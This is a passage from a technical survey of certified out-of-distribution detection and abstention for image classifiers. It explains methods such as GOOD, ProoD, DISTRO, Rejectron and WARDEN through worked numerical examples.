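The premise often fails in Stoica and colleagues' own measurements. When they used only the spread of the GEN score to separate familiar from OOD pictures, the AUROC was 70.45% on CIFAR-10 but 34.35% on CIFAR-100 and 38.44% on ImageNet. On the last two, OOD pictures usually had the more stable scores. The researchers suggest that a network can give a low score to a picture that looks nothing like its classes, and that noise hardly changes this score.

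They deal with this by rewarding stability only above a threshold. Write m for the median score, d for the deviation and S₉₅ for the value of m that 95% of familiar pictures reach. Then

ROSS score = min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) × (1 + 0.05/d).

If m is below S₉₅, the second term is zero, so stability adds nothing. The table shows the calculation for four invented pictures, with S₉₅ = 0.6, and compares it with the simpler rule of dividing m by d.

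| Picture | m | d | m/d | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 1.20 |
| Wolf with an unstable score | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Static with a low, stable score | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.30 |
| Static with a high, stable score | 0.99 | 0.001 | 990 | 20.49 |

The threshold correctly ranks the third picture last, whereas the simple ratio would have ranked it above the dog. But the threshold does not help with the fourth picture, which is the case the proofs cover, since they imply scores that are both high and stable. As an input moves away from the data, m approaches 1 and d approaches 0, so its ROSS score grows without limit.

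Valid pictures can't move that far, so this doesn't show that ROSS accepts ordinary static. But the datasets in these experiments contained photos and digits, with no random noise, so a developer who adopts ROSS should repeat the noise tests.

The stability bonus also matters less than the smoothing. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the median lowered the GEN score's FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. On ImageNet, it raised the AUROC only from 84.18% to 84.21%.

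### A ceiling on the confidence

To certify a refusal, a developer has to prove that the classifier's confidence stays below the threshold for every picture within a stated distance of the refused one. An ordinary certificate proves that the top logit stays above the others, whereas a refusal certificate has to prove that the gap between them stays small, even if the label changes.

A Lipschitz classifier provides such a ceiling with no extra training. With the constant of 4 from the earlier example, the gap between the dog and cat logits can grow by at most √2 × 4, or 5.66, per unit of l-2 distance. Suppose a wolf photo has a gap of 1.5, which corresponds to 82% confidence. Within a distance of 0.1 from the photo, the gap is at most 2.07 and the confidence at most 89%. A system that refuses below 90% confidence will therefore refuse every picture within that distance.

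Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, get a ceiling for l-infinity from interval bound propagation. For every pair of classes k and l, the intervals give a number u_kl, the most by which logit k can exceed logit l anywhere in the ball. The confidence in the ball is then at most

the largest value, over all classes k, of 1 / (e^(−u_k1) + e^(−u_k2) + … + e^(−u_kK)).

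If the dog logit can exceed the cat logit by at most 0.5, and the cat logit can exceed the dog logit by at most 0.3, confidence is at most 62% for dog and 57% for cat. No picture in the ball can then get more than 62% confidence in either label.

For an ordinary network the intervals are too wide to be useful, so the researchers train the network to lower the upper bound on its confidence for a large collection of outside pictures, a method they call GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). In one example, they showed CIFAR-10 classifiers a photo of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten classes. A network trained with ordinary outlier exposure had low confidence on the photo, but became overconfident when they altered it by up to 0.01 in l-infinity distance (about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255). For the GOOD network, they proved that confidence stays below 22.7% for any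 alteration within that limit (an even split across the classes would be 10%).

Lowering the ceiling for every outside picture caused a problem on CIFAR-10, because the outside collection still contained some cats, dogs and other familiar things. A network can't be confident about dogs and provably unsure about everything near a dog. One version of GOOD therefore lowers the ceiling only for the easiest 80% of outside pictures in each batch and trains for low confidence, without a margin, on the rest. Against CIFAR-100 pictures, this version had an AUROC of 85.6%, compared with 70.0% for the version that lowered the ceiling for every outside picture.

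Accuracy fell much less than it does when researchers certify labels. The 80% version of GOOD classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 71.2% for a network trained with interval bounds to certify its labels at 2/255. The task is easier because GOOD is trained to label familiar pictures correctly but not to make those labels provably stable, so it certifies its refusals but not its labels.

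### How to read a guaranteed AUROC

Researchers summarize these ceilings over a test set with a guaranteed AUROC, the chance that a random familiar picture's confidence is higher than the ceiling for a random OOD picture. In the first AUROC example, the four dogs had confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the two wolves had 0.92 and 0.70. If the ceilings around the wolves are 0.97 and 0.80, the dog's confidence is above the wolf's ceiling in four of the eight pairs. The AUROC is therefore 62.5% for the unaltered photos and at least 50% however an attacker alters the wolves within the radius.

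An attack gives an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC. If the best known attack lowers the AUROC to 55% in this example, the true worst case lies between 50% and 55%. For an ordinary network, no useful ceiling is available, so its guaranteed AUROC is zero.

The strength of GOOD's guarantee depends on how closely the OOD pictures resemble the familiar ones. For a classifier of house numbers, the version that used all the outside pictures had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 and 99.8% against uniform noise, at a radius of 0.03. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the same training gave 100% against uniform noise but only 3.3% against handwritten letters, at a radius of 0.3. Without an attack, the AUROC for the letters was 99.0%, and the network's average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters. The digit network therefore handled ordinary letters well, even though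 almost nothing could be proved about altered ones.

### A second network for the proof

GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, because interval bounds widen with every layer. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this with a method called ProoD, which leaves the main classifier alone and proves something about a small second network. The second network estimates p(in|x), the probability that picture x comes from the familiar source. The system then mixes the classifier's shares with an even split:

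p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) × p(in|x) + (1/K) × (1 − p(in|x)).

If the second network assigns a probability of 1 to the picture being familiar, the classifier's probabilities stay unchanged. If it assigns 0, each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K.

The ceiling takes one step. Whatever the classifier does, p(y|x, in) cannot exceed 1, so

p(y|x) ≤ p(in|x) + (1/K) × (1 − p(in|x)) = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × p(in|x).

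The right-hand side does not depend on the main classifier. Suppose interval bounds show that p(in|x) is at most 0.2 everywhere in a ball around an OOD picture. With ten classes, the confidence in that ball is at most 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, even if an attacker has made the main classifier completely certain. With two classes, the limit is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

A developer who already has a certified classifier can add a second network without retraining the classifier and keep the label certificates. They stay valid because mixing in an even split across the classes lowers the confidence but never changes which class is most probable. Meinke and colleagues normally retrain the classifier together with the fixed second network, which strengthens the guarantees but requires computing the label certificates again.

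The second network tends to underestimate p(in|x) because its training gives equal weight to familiar pictures and the worst altered outside pictures. ProoD corrects for this by multiplying the odds of "familiar" by a fixed factor, which is e³, or about 20, in the main CIFAR-10 model. A familiar picture with p(in|x) = 0.7 could get at most 73% confidence before the correction and can get up to 98% after it. The correction also raises the upper bound on p(in|x) for the OOD picture from 0.2 to 0.83, which raises its confidence ceiling from 28% to 85%. A larger factor improves results on unaltered pictures but weakens the guarantees.

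In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Franco, Korth and colleagues present DISTRO, which adds a diffusion model to remove noise from the picture before it reaches the main classifier. DISTRO keeps ProoD's second network, so the same ceiling applies. They tested the methods below with CIFAR-10 as the familiar pictures and an l-infinity radius of 0.01, and averaged the results over OOD collections ranging from CIFAR-100 to pure noise.

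| Method | Test accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0% |
| ACET | 91.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0% |
| GOOD | 90.1% | 93.1% | 78.1% | 57.5% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

ProoD matches outlier exposure on unaltered pictures and adds a guarantee. ACET, the method from the noise tests that trains adversarially around outside pictures, looks best under attack. But when Meinke and colleagues trained a different network with ACET and used better-adapted attacks at the same radius, its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 4.0%. Such networks have almost constant confidence around outside pictures, so an attack may find no direction that raises it and miss a nearby picture that gets high confidence.

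DISTRO's advantage over ProoD is also in the attack results. The denoiser may improve robustness, or its randomness may only make the attack less effective, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge. The true worst case is between 59.5% and 83.2%. The denoiser more clearly helps with familiar pictures. Under alterations of up to 2/255, DISTRO classified 73.3% of them correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD, whose main classifier had no defence of its own.

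The results for the hardest categories are worse than these averages. In Meinke and colleagues' tests, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 46.1% against CIFAR-100, 53.3% against house numbers and only 38.2% against smoothed noise, although confidence separated the unaltered noise almost perfectly. Attacks came within 1.4 points of the guaranteed figures on every test set, so a more precise proof method would gain almost nothing, and any improvement has to come from a better second network.

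The method also works for larger pictures. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft. Meinke and colleagues suggest that flowers are harder because some of the animal pictures show insects on flowers.

A guaranteed AUROC near 60% is still weak assurance for a working system, which needs one fixed threshold. If that threshold accepts 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, the proofs for ProoD and DISTRO don't rule out an attacker getting every OOD picture accepted. The proof for GOOD limits the attacker to 72.5% of them. In actual attacks, ProoD accepted 86.5% of OOD pictures, GOOD 47.6% and DISTRO 34.6%.

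### Ceilings from smoothing

Franco and colleagues also derive a ceiling for l-2 changes that needs no special training. It uses the average confidence over many noisy copies of a picture. With Gaussian noise of strength σ, they prove that this average can change by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, per unit of l-2 distance. If the average share of the top class is p, then no picture within distance r has an average share above

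p + 0.8 × r/σ.

With σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and p = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.7. The bound applies to any classifier whose refusal rule uses the smoothed confidence. Like other smoothing certificates, it holds only with high probability.

They report a guaranteed l-2 AUROC of 89.0% for DISTRO, which isn't comparable with the 59.5% for l-infinity because the two figures measure different things. The l-2 calculation has no single fixed radius, and it gives a score of zero to any picture whose top class has an average share of one half or less, which counts the picture as a sure refusal without a proof. A developer who wants a usable figure should choose a radius and apply the formula above to every OOD picture.

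### Proving that an altered dog gets a refusal

Another kind of proof covers altered pictures of familiar things. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a system refuses every picture in which a small alteration has changed the classifier's label from right to wrong.

Suppose an attacker changes a dog photo by an l-2 distance of at most ε, and the classifier's label becomes "cat". On the original photo, the cat logit was no higher than the dog logit. If the logits have a Lipschitz constant of L, the difference between these two changes by at most √2 × L × ε, so the cat logit leads by at most that amount on the altered photo. A system that refuses every picture whose top two logits are this close will refuse every such attack, whatever method the attacker used.

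However, the system also refuses unaltered pictures with small gaps. For most ordinary networks, the known value of L is so large that the rule would refuse nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately around each picture, and the proof covers only pictures for which the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused all the successful attacks they tested and certified 62–82% of these refusals.

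One of these detectors also refused 93.6% of unaltered pictures when ε was 0.5. Adversarial training of the classifier cut this to 32.2%, while the detector still refused at least 99% of the attacks. At the smaller distance of 0.1, a detector on an ImageNet transformer refused every attack and only 3.6% of unaltered pictures.

This kind of certified detection doesn't address unfamiliar categories, and neither does the global robustness rule that makes a classifier abstain near its boundaries. At a radius of 0.5, the unaltered wolf from the earlier example would still get the label "dog".

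### Guarantees far from all the data

The upper bounds on confidence described so far each apply only near a single image. Other proofs cover all inputs beyond some distance from the training data, where an ordinary ReLU network's confidence in its label approaches 100%.

Hein and colleagues proved that radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way. In such a network, each logit is a sum of bumps, one centred on each training picture x₁ to x_N:

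logit of class k = a_k1 × e^(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + a_kN × e^(−γ‖x − x_N‖²).

The constant γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every training picture all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and every class gets about 1/K. Theorem 3.2 gives the distance. Add up the differences between two classes' weights a over all the training pictures, and let A be the largest such total for any pair of classes. Every share is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training picture satisfies

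r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With two classes, A = 10, γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the distance is about 2.2. A 32 by 32 colour picture of static is at least about 16 away from any photo, so this guarantee would cover it. The guarantee can therefore apply to valid pictures, unlike the theorem about ReLU networks.

But a new photo of a dog may also be more than 2.2 from every training photo, and the network would then classify it with low confidence too. To recognise new dogs, the developer has to widen the bumps. Widening them to γ = 0.01 raises the required distance to about 22, so the theorem no longer covers typical static. Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photos show the same thing, which limits any guarantee that relies on it. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

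Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, did so by adding two density models to an ordinary classifier, one for the familiar source and one for an outside source. Their method, CCU, uses these densities to compute p(in|x) in the same mixture that ProoD later adopted:

p(in|x) = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ × p(x|out)).

Here λ is the assumed ratio of outside to familiar pictures, and it is set to 1. Each density is a sum of bell curves, with all the outside curves constrained to be wider than the familiar ones. The outside curves therefore dominate far from the data, no matter how the two sets of curves are arranged near it.

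In the one-dimensional cat-and-dog example, suppose the familiar and outside densities are bell curves around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. At x = 1, p(in|x) is 0.58, and the classifier's confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.72. At x = 5, p(in|x) is only 0.0002, and the confidence falls from 0.99995 to 0.5001. Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives an explicit distance beyond which no class can have a confidence above (1 + ε)/K.

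CCU also guarantees a ceiling on confidence throughout a ball around an input. Meinke and Hein took 200 pictures of uniform noise and computed for each the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this ceiling is 11%. They then searched these balls for pictures on which a CIFAR-10 network was more confident than on a typical test picture. They found one in every ball for the networks trained ordinarily or with outlier exposure, but in none for CCU. The test error was 5.8% with CCU and 5.6% with ordinary training.

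However, these balls use a distance that counts a change as larger when familiar pictures rarely vary in that way. When Bitterwolf and colleagues computed CCU's ceilings for ordinary l-infinity balls, its guaranteed AUROC was zero on every test set, including uniform noise. This is probably because a tiny independent change in every pixel is very large by CCU's distance. The density models are also too simple to give a useful ceiling near the familiar pictures.

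A small design change also gives ProoD a guarantee for very distant inputs. The last hidden layer of its second network consists of ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative, and ProoD allows only negative weights on these outputs. As an input moves away along a ray, at least some of the outputs normally keep growing, which drives p(in|x) to zero and the confidence to 1/K. The proof requires at least one output to keep growing, and this held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

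Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, instead add an extra class for everything outside the list. An ordinary "anything else" class carries no guarantee far away, because its logit grows at the same kind of rate as the others and may lose. Their method, PreLoad, computes the extra logit from the squares of the network's features h₁ to h_D:

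extra logit = w₁h₁² + … + w_D h_D² + b, with every w positive.

The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features, while the extra logit uses their squares, so it eventually overtakes the others as the features grow. Suppose a network has a single feature h, a dog logit of 3h and an extra logit of 0.1h² − 5. At h = 10, the dog logit is 30 and the extra logit is 5. The extra logit overtakes it at about h = 32, and by h = 40 it is 155 to the dog logit's 120.

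Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network with this extra class, confidence in an original class never approaches 100% as an input moves away along a ray. For ReLU networks, they also prove that, under a mild condition on the weights and in almost every direction, the extra class ends up with the largest share of the confidence, and that share approaches 100%. Neither theorem gives the distance at which the extra class overtakes the others, and valid pictures may never reach that distance.

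They also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a fixed range, already keeps the logits bounded, so confidence cannot approach 100% in the limit. But bounded logits can still be far apart, and a gap of 10 between two classes gives a confidence of 99.995%.

### A clean photo of a wolf

An unaltered wolf photo can fall outside these guarantees. It is a valid picture, so it is not distant enough for the far-away theorems to apply. It is also not a slight alteration of any OOD picture the developer has tested. Separate photos usually differ by far more than the radius of 0.01 that GOOD and ProoD use, so even a proof about another wolf photo would probably not cover this one.

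The developer can compute a new ceiling around the wolf photo when it arrives, but that ceiling can't be lower than the confidence on the photo itself. Suppose the main classifier gives the wolf 95% for "dog" and ProoD's second network gives it p(in|x) = 0.9. The mixture's confidence is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 90.5%. This is above the 90% threshold, so the system accepts the photo, and no valid ceiling around it can be below the threshold.

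ProoD's second network can easily make this mistake with similar categories. Without the main classifier, it separated unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures with an AUROC of only 62.9%. PreLoad has a similar difficulty because a wolf whose features match a dog's gets the same extra logit as the dog. The developer's best protection against unaltered wolves is still a detector that does well on them, and a certificate can only make the detector's refusals harder to undo.

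A test on wolf photos can report refusals and certified refusals separately. Suppose a system accepts 240 of 600 wolf photos and refuses 360, and the ceiling at radius 0.01 is below the threshold for 200 of the refused photos. No alteration within that radius can get any of those 200 accepted. An attacker might be able to get the other 160 accepted, and the system already accepts the 240 without any alteration.

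## Guarantees that hold for any test input

The guarantees described so far cover slight alterations of a chosen picture, distributions within a set distance of the training distribution, or inputs very far from the training data. Another kind of guarantee holds for any test inputs, even ones chosen by an attacker. It requires a system that can refuse inputs and that sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse. The proofs also assume that every input has a correct label, so it isn't clear how far the guarantees apply to unfamiliar categories, such as wolves, or to random noise.

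### Refusing where the rules disagree

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider a learner that receives labelled training inputs from a source P and unlabelled test inputs from any source Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. If f(x) is the correct label for x, two rates measure its performance:

refusal rate = chance that x is not in S, for x from P

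error rate = chance that x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x), for x from Q.

PQ learning requires the two rates to add up to at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P and Q.

The definition counts only refusals of familiar inputs, because refusing most of Q is sometimes the right response. But the refusal rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If an attacker replaces 10% of a stream of familiar inputs, the refusal rate rises by at most ten percentage points.

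Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a fixed class C of possible rules, which must include the correct rule f. It has three steps.

1. Find a rule h in C that labels every training input correctly.
2. Among the other rules in C that also fit the training data, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

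The limit on errors follows because f is a candidate in step 2. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with h on all of those, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never refuses a training input, so it also refuses few new inputs from the same source.

Suppose muzzle length alone separates cats from dogs, with cats below some unknown cut-off and dogs above it. The training cats measure 1, 2 and 3, and the training dogs measure 6, 7 and 8. The learner picks a cut-off of 4.5. It then receives ten test animals measuring 1.5, 2.5, 4, 5, 5.2, 5.4, 6.5, 7.5, 12 and 12.5. Let ε be 10%.

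A cut-off of 5.9 also fits the training data, but it changes the labels of the animals at 5, 5.2 and 5.4. These animals make up 30% of the batch, so the algorithm refuses to label anything between 4.5 and 5.9. A cut-off of 3.5 would change only the label at 4, which is 10% of the batch and no more than ε, so the algorithm stops. It has labelled seven animals, at most one of them wrongly.

A system that chooses its refusals before seeing the test inputs can't have this guarantee. Once an attacker finds one input that the system accepts and mislabels, they can fill the test set with copies of it. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on classifiers of eight lower-case letters. Half of the test inputs were ordinary letters, and the rest were near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse from the training data alone, had an error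 rate of 76.8%. A simplified version of their own method trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, then refuses those that clearly belong to the test set. The method made few errors and refused few ordinary letters.

### How many pictures the guarantee needs

The size of the guarantee depends on how flexible the class of rules is. Its VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For a single cut-off, d is 1, because it can label one animal either way but can't label a short muzzle "dog" and a longer one "cat". With n training inputs and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the refusal rate is at most ε* and the error rate at most 2ε*, where

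ε* = √(8d × ln(2n)/n) + 8 × ln(16/δ)/n.

For the cut-off, with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the limits are about 9.5% for refusals and 19% for errors. With a million inputs of each kind, the limits fall to 1.1% and 2.2%.

A useful guarantee for pictures requires far more data. A linear rule on the 3,072 values of a small colour picture has a VC dimension of 3,073. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, ε* is about 2.4, and a limit above 1 guarantees nothing. Lowering ε* to 5% would take about 195 million labelled pictures and as many unlabelled ones. Deep networks usually have a much larger VC dimension.

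A better proof could not remove most of these limitations. For some classes of rules, every learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled inputs, whereas ordinary learning needs about d/ε. The algorithm also has to find the best-fitting rule in the class, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of 2% on both sources, no learner can guarantee that its refusal and error rates will both be below 5%.

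### The wolf gets a label by assumption

The animals at 12 and 12.5 in the example could be wolves. Every cut-off that fits the training data labels them "dog", so the learner accepts both. Under the theorem, "dog" is still the correct label for both, because the theorem assumes that a correct rule f exists, that f gives every input one of the two labels, and that f belongs to the class C.

Static has the same problem, because the function f must label it "cat" or "dog" although neither label applies. The learner may refuse to classify static because the candidate rules disagree about it, but the theorem does not require this. The researchers' second letter experiment tested distribution shift rather than unfamiliar categories, because it added capital letters to the test set and a capital A still has the correct label "a".

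A developer can make the assumption hold by asking a question that has a correct answer for every picture, including wolves and static, such as "Is this a domestic dog?" Suppose the class now contains rules with two cut-offs, which label everything between them a dog and everything outside them not a dog. One rule that fits the training data puts the upper cut-off at 9, and another at 20. They classify the animals at 12 and 12.5 differently, so the learner declines to classify either animal.

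The repair works only if the class of classifiers contains the true boundary between dogs and everything else. For photos, that requires a very flexible class and therefore even more data. Like the guarantees over a ball of distributions, the theorem limits only the average error, so the learner could still label every wolf "dog" if wolves were rare.

A variant called URejectron uses no labels when choosing which inputs to refuse. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. A developer could combine it with an already trained classifier, such as a certified one. However, the error limit holds only if that classifier belongs to the class and fits the training data perfectly. URejectron may also refuse inputs unnecessarily.

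### Accepting or declining a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose a learner that makes one decision about the whole batch. It either declines the batch or returns a classifier, and it must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the classifier's error rate on the test source is at most ε.
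- Completeness: if the test inputs come from the training source, it does not decline.

The second condition rules out a learner that always declines to answer. It doesn't require the learner to accept a harmless shift, so the learner may decline to label a whole batch of images of dogs in fog even if the classifier would have labelled them all correctly.

One of their tests measures how much of the batch has labels that the training data don't determine. In the muzzle example, the true cut-off lies between 3 and 6. Four of the ten test animals fall in that range, so a learner with ε = 10% declines the batch. If only one had fallen there, the learner could have accepted all ten and guaranteed at most one mistake.

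The other main test compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k input values. If the moments of the batch match those of the training source, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same on both sources. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data therefore nearly agree on the test data.

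With these tests, the researchers obtain efficient algorithms for linear rules, decision trees and several other classes without assuming anything about where the test inputs come from. But they assume that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, and photos don't follow one. The moment test also takes a lot of computation for pictures, since with 3,072 values and k = 4 it has to compare about 3.7 trillion averages.

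When no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee includes a quantity λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule can achieve. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a sharper form of the guarantee than earlier work. The learner checks its classifier h against every rule in the class. On the test inputs, h may disagree with a rule by at most that rule's training error plus ε. If h passes, its test error is at most

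λ + ε.

The learner can run this check without test labels, but it generally needs them to estimate λ. In the worst case, no method can remove λ from the guarantee.

Any wolves in the batch add to λ. If 2% of the inputs are wolves and we count every answer on a wolf as an error, every rule has a test error of at least 2%, so λ is also at least 2%. If the whole batch is wolves, λ is at least 100%, and the learner could accept the batch, label every wolf "dog", and still satisfy the guarantee.

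### Later algorithms

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, for learners that must work with any training source, an efficient method for declining whole batches gives an efficient method for refusing single inputs, and vice versa, even though declining a whole batch seems much cruder.

Suppose a batch tester accepts familiar batches but declines the current test batch. If the m inputs in a familiar batch are replaced one by one with test inputs, the chance of acceptance falls overall, so at least one replacement must account for at least 1/m of the fall. In that position, a test input makes acceptance slightly less likely than a familiar input does, so the tester can be used as a weak detector for single inputs. The researchers combine many weak detectors into a strong one. Where the tester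 accepts a region of inputs, it supplies a classifier for that region.

The result also implies that testing batches efficiently is hard for linear rules with an arbitrary training source, because refusing single inputs was already known to be equally hard in that setting. The assumption of a simple training distribution therefore can't simply be dropped. One way around this is to let the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees any test inputs. The researchers use such queries in an efficient algorithm for linear rules that works for any training source.

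Many systems must handle each input as it arrives instead of waiting for a batch. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) covers this setting, where an attacker can insert inputs among the familiar ones. The learner finds out the correct label after each answer it gives, and refusals count against it only for familiar inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes PQ learning as the offline counterpart of this model.

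*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* presents AbstainBoost, a family of algorithms that, over T inputs, make on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d² × T^(1−α) needless refusals, ignoring logarithms in the number of refusals. The developer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4), so their share of all inputs shrinks toward zero as the stream gets longer. This version of the guarantee assumes that the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. The paper also proves that every algorithm must make at least on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) needless refusals. With α = 1/2 and a million inputs, that means at least roughly a thousand mistakes or a thousand needless refusals, ignoring constants.

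### No detector works against every outside source

These methods limit wrong labels without having to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which an OOD detector must do, usually after seeing only familiar training data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, without assumptions about which sources of unfamiliar inputs matter, no detection method can guarantee better results than guessing.

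To see why, take any detector and suppose an outside source produces only pictures that score above the detector's median score for dog photos. A random dog photo then outscores a random outside picture at most half the time, so the AUROC is 50% or less. We can't rule out such a source from the dog photos alone. The Galápagos fur seals in the earlier tests were close to such a source.

Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem, because developers usually care about particular sources, such as wolves and broken cameras. But the theorem means that good results on a collection of test sets support claims only about sources that resemble those sets.

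Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask a related question: when can a learner that trains only on familiar inputs get close to the best possible detector as its training set grows? They find a necessary condition, which *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also uses. Let π be the share of outside inputs in use. The condition is

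lowest total risk = (1 − π) × lowest risk on familiar inputs + π × lowest risk on outside inputs,

where risk is the average loss. In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well on both groups together as separate rules could do on each.

This fails when the two groups overlap. Suppose one measurement is spread evenly from 0 to 2 for dogs and from 1 to 3 for wolves, and half of the animals are wolves. A rule that accepts everything makes no mistakes on dogs, and one that rejects everything makes none on wolves, so the right-hand side is zero. But at any value between 1 and 2, a rule must get either the dogs or the wolves wrong, so the lowest possible total risk is 25%.

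More training data would not help, because the learner trains only on dogs and its data would look the same whether wolves were 1% or 99% of the animals. The best rule would accept everything between 1 and 2 in the first case and refuse everything there in the second. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that x determines its label, but that assumption is false when the classes overlap as they do here.

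The problem can still be hard when the sources never overlap, a case that *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* also considers. With one familiar class and a finite number of possible inputs, learning is possible only if the set of rules contains every way of accepting some inputs and refusing the rest. An algorithm that accepts exactly the pictures in its training set would then meet the definition. With enough data it would eventually see every familiar picture, though until then it would refuse every new photo of a dog.

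Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that such results are too pessimistic because they require one training-set size to be enough for all sources. If the required size can depend on the source, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. This is less useful to the developer of a particular system, who can't tell whether the training set is large enough without knowing the source.

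### Detectors that adapt during use

Some detectors keep learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive. One common design keeps a memory of suspected OOD inputs, adds the most suspicious part of each new batch, and rejects inputs that resemble the memory. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how this design can fail. If a batch contains only dogs, the detector still adds the most unusual ones to the memory. Similar dogs then look more suspicious, so more of them enter the memory.

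Let ρ be the share of the memory that is wrong. In experiments with pictures, text and documents, the share of new additions that were wrong was close to

a + bρ, with a = 0.048 and b = 0.947.

On average, the memory stops changing when this equals ρ, at a/(1 − b), or about 91%. In streams where outside inputs were rare and came in bursts, familiar inputs made up more than 90% of the memory, and the detector's AUROC averaged 16 percentage points lower than without adaptation.

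Balachandran's alternative, WARDEN, compares every input with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs, which the stream can't change. In its simplest form, it flags an input if no more than 10% of the reserve looks at least as unusual. If new familiar inputs come from the same source as the reserve, the chance of a false alarm on each one is at most 10%. WARDEN uses a stricter threshold to decide which inputs enter the memory. With the paper's settings, it adds at most 0.62 familiar inputs per batch of 64 on average. Both guarantees hold even if an attacker chooses all the outside inputs.

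Neither certificate shows how many outside inputs the detector will catch. To test this, Balachandran moved each outside input's features partway towards those of the most similar input in the reserve. The table gives the averages.

| Share of the distance moved | False alarms | Outside inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
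| 90% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Both certificates held throughout, although detection of outside inputs fell to 0.4%. A detector that flagged 4.5% of all inputs at random would have caught over ten times as many. The attack changed features directly, and an attacker who can change only pixels might find this harder. But even without an attack, the detector would miss a wolf whose features already matched a dog's.

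A fixed reserve can also go out of date. When Balachandran set the threshold on training data, the false-alarm rate in use was 19.4% instead of the intended 10%. A second method, CDC, resets the threshold using the unlabelled stream and allows for some of it being OOD. It kept false alarms below 10% in all 1,695 tests where the familiar inputs had changed. Its median detection rate was about two-thirds of the rate for a threshold set with labels.

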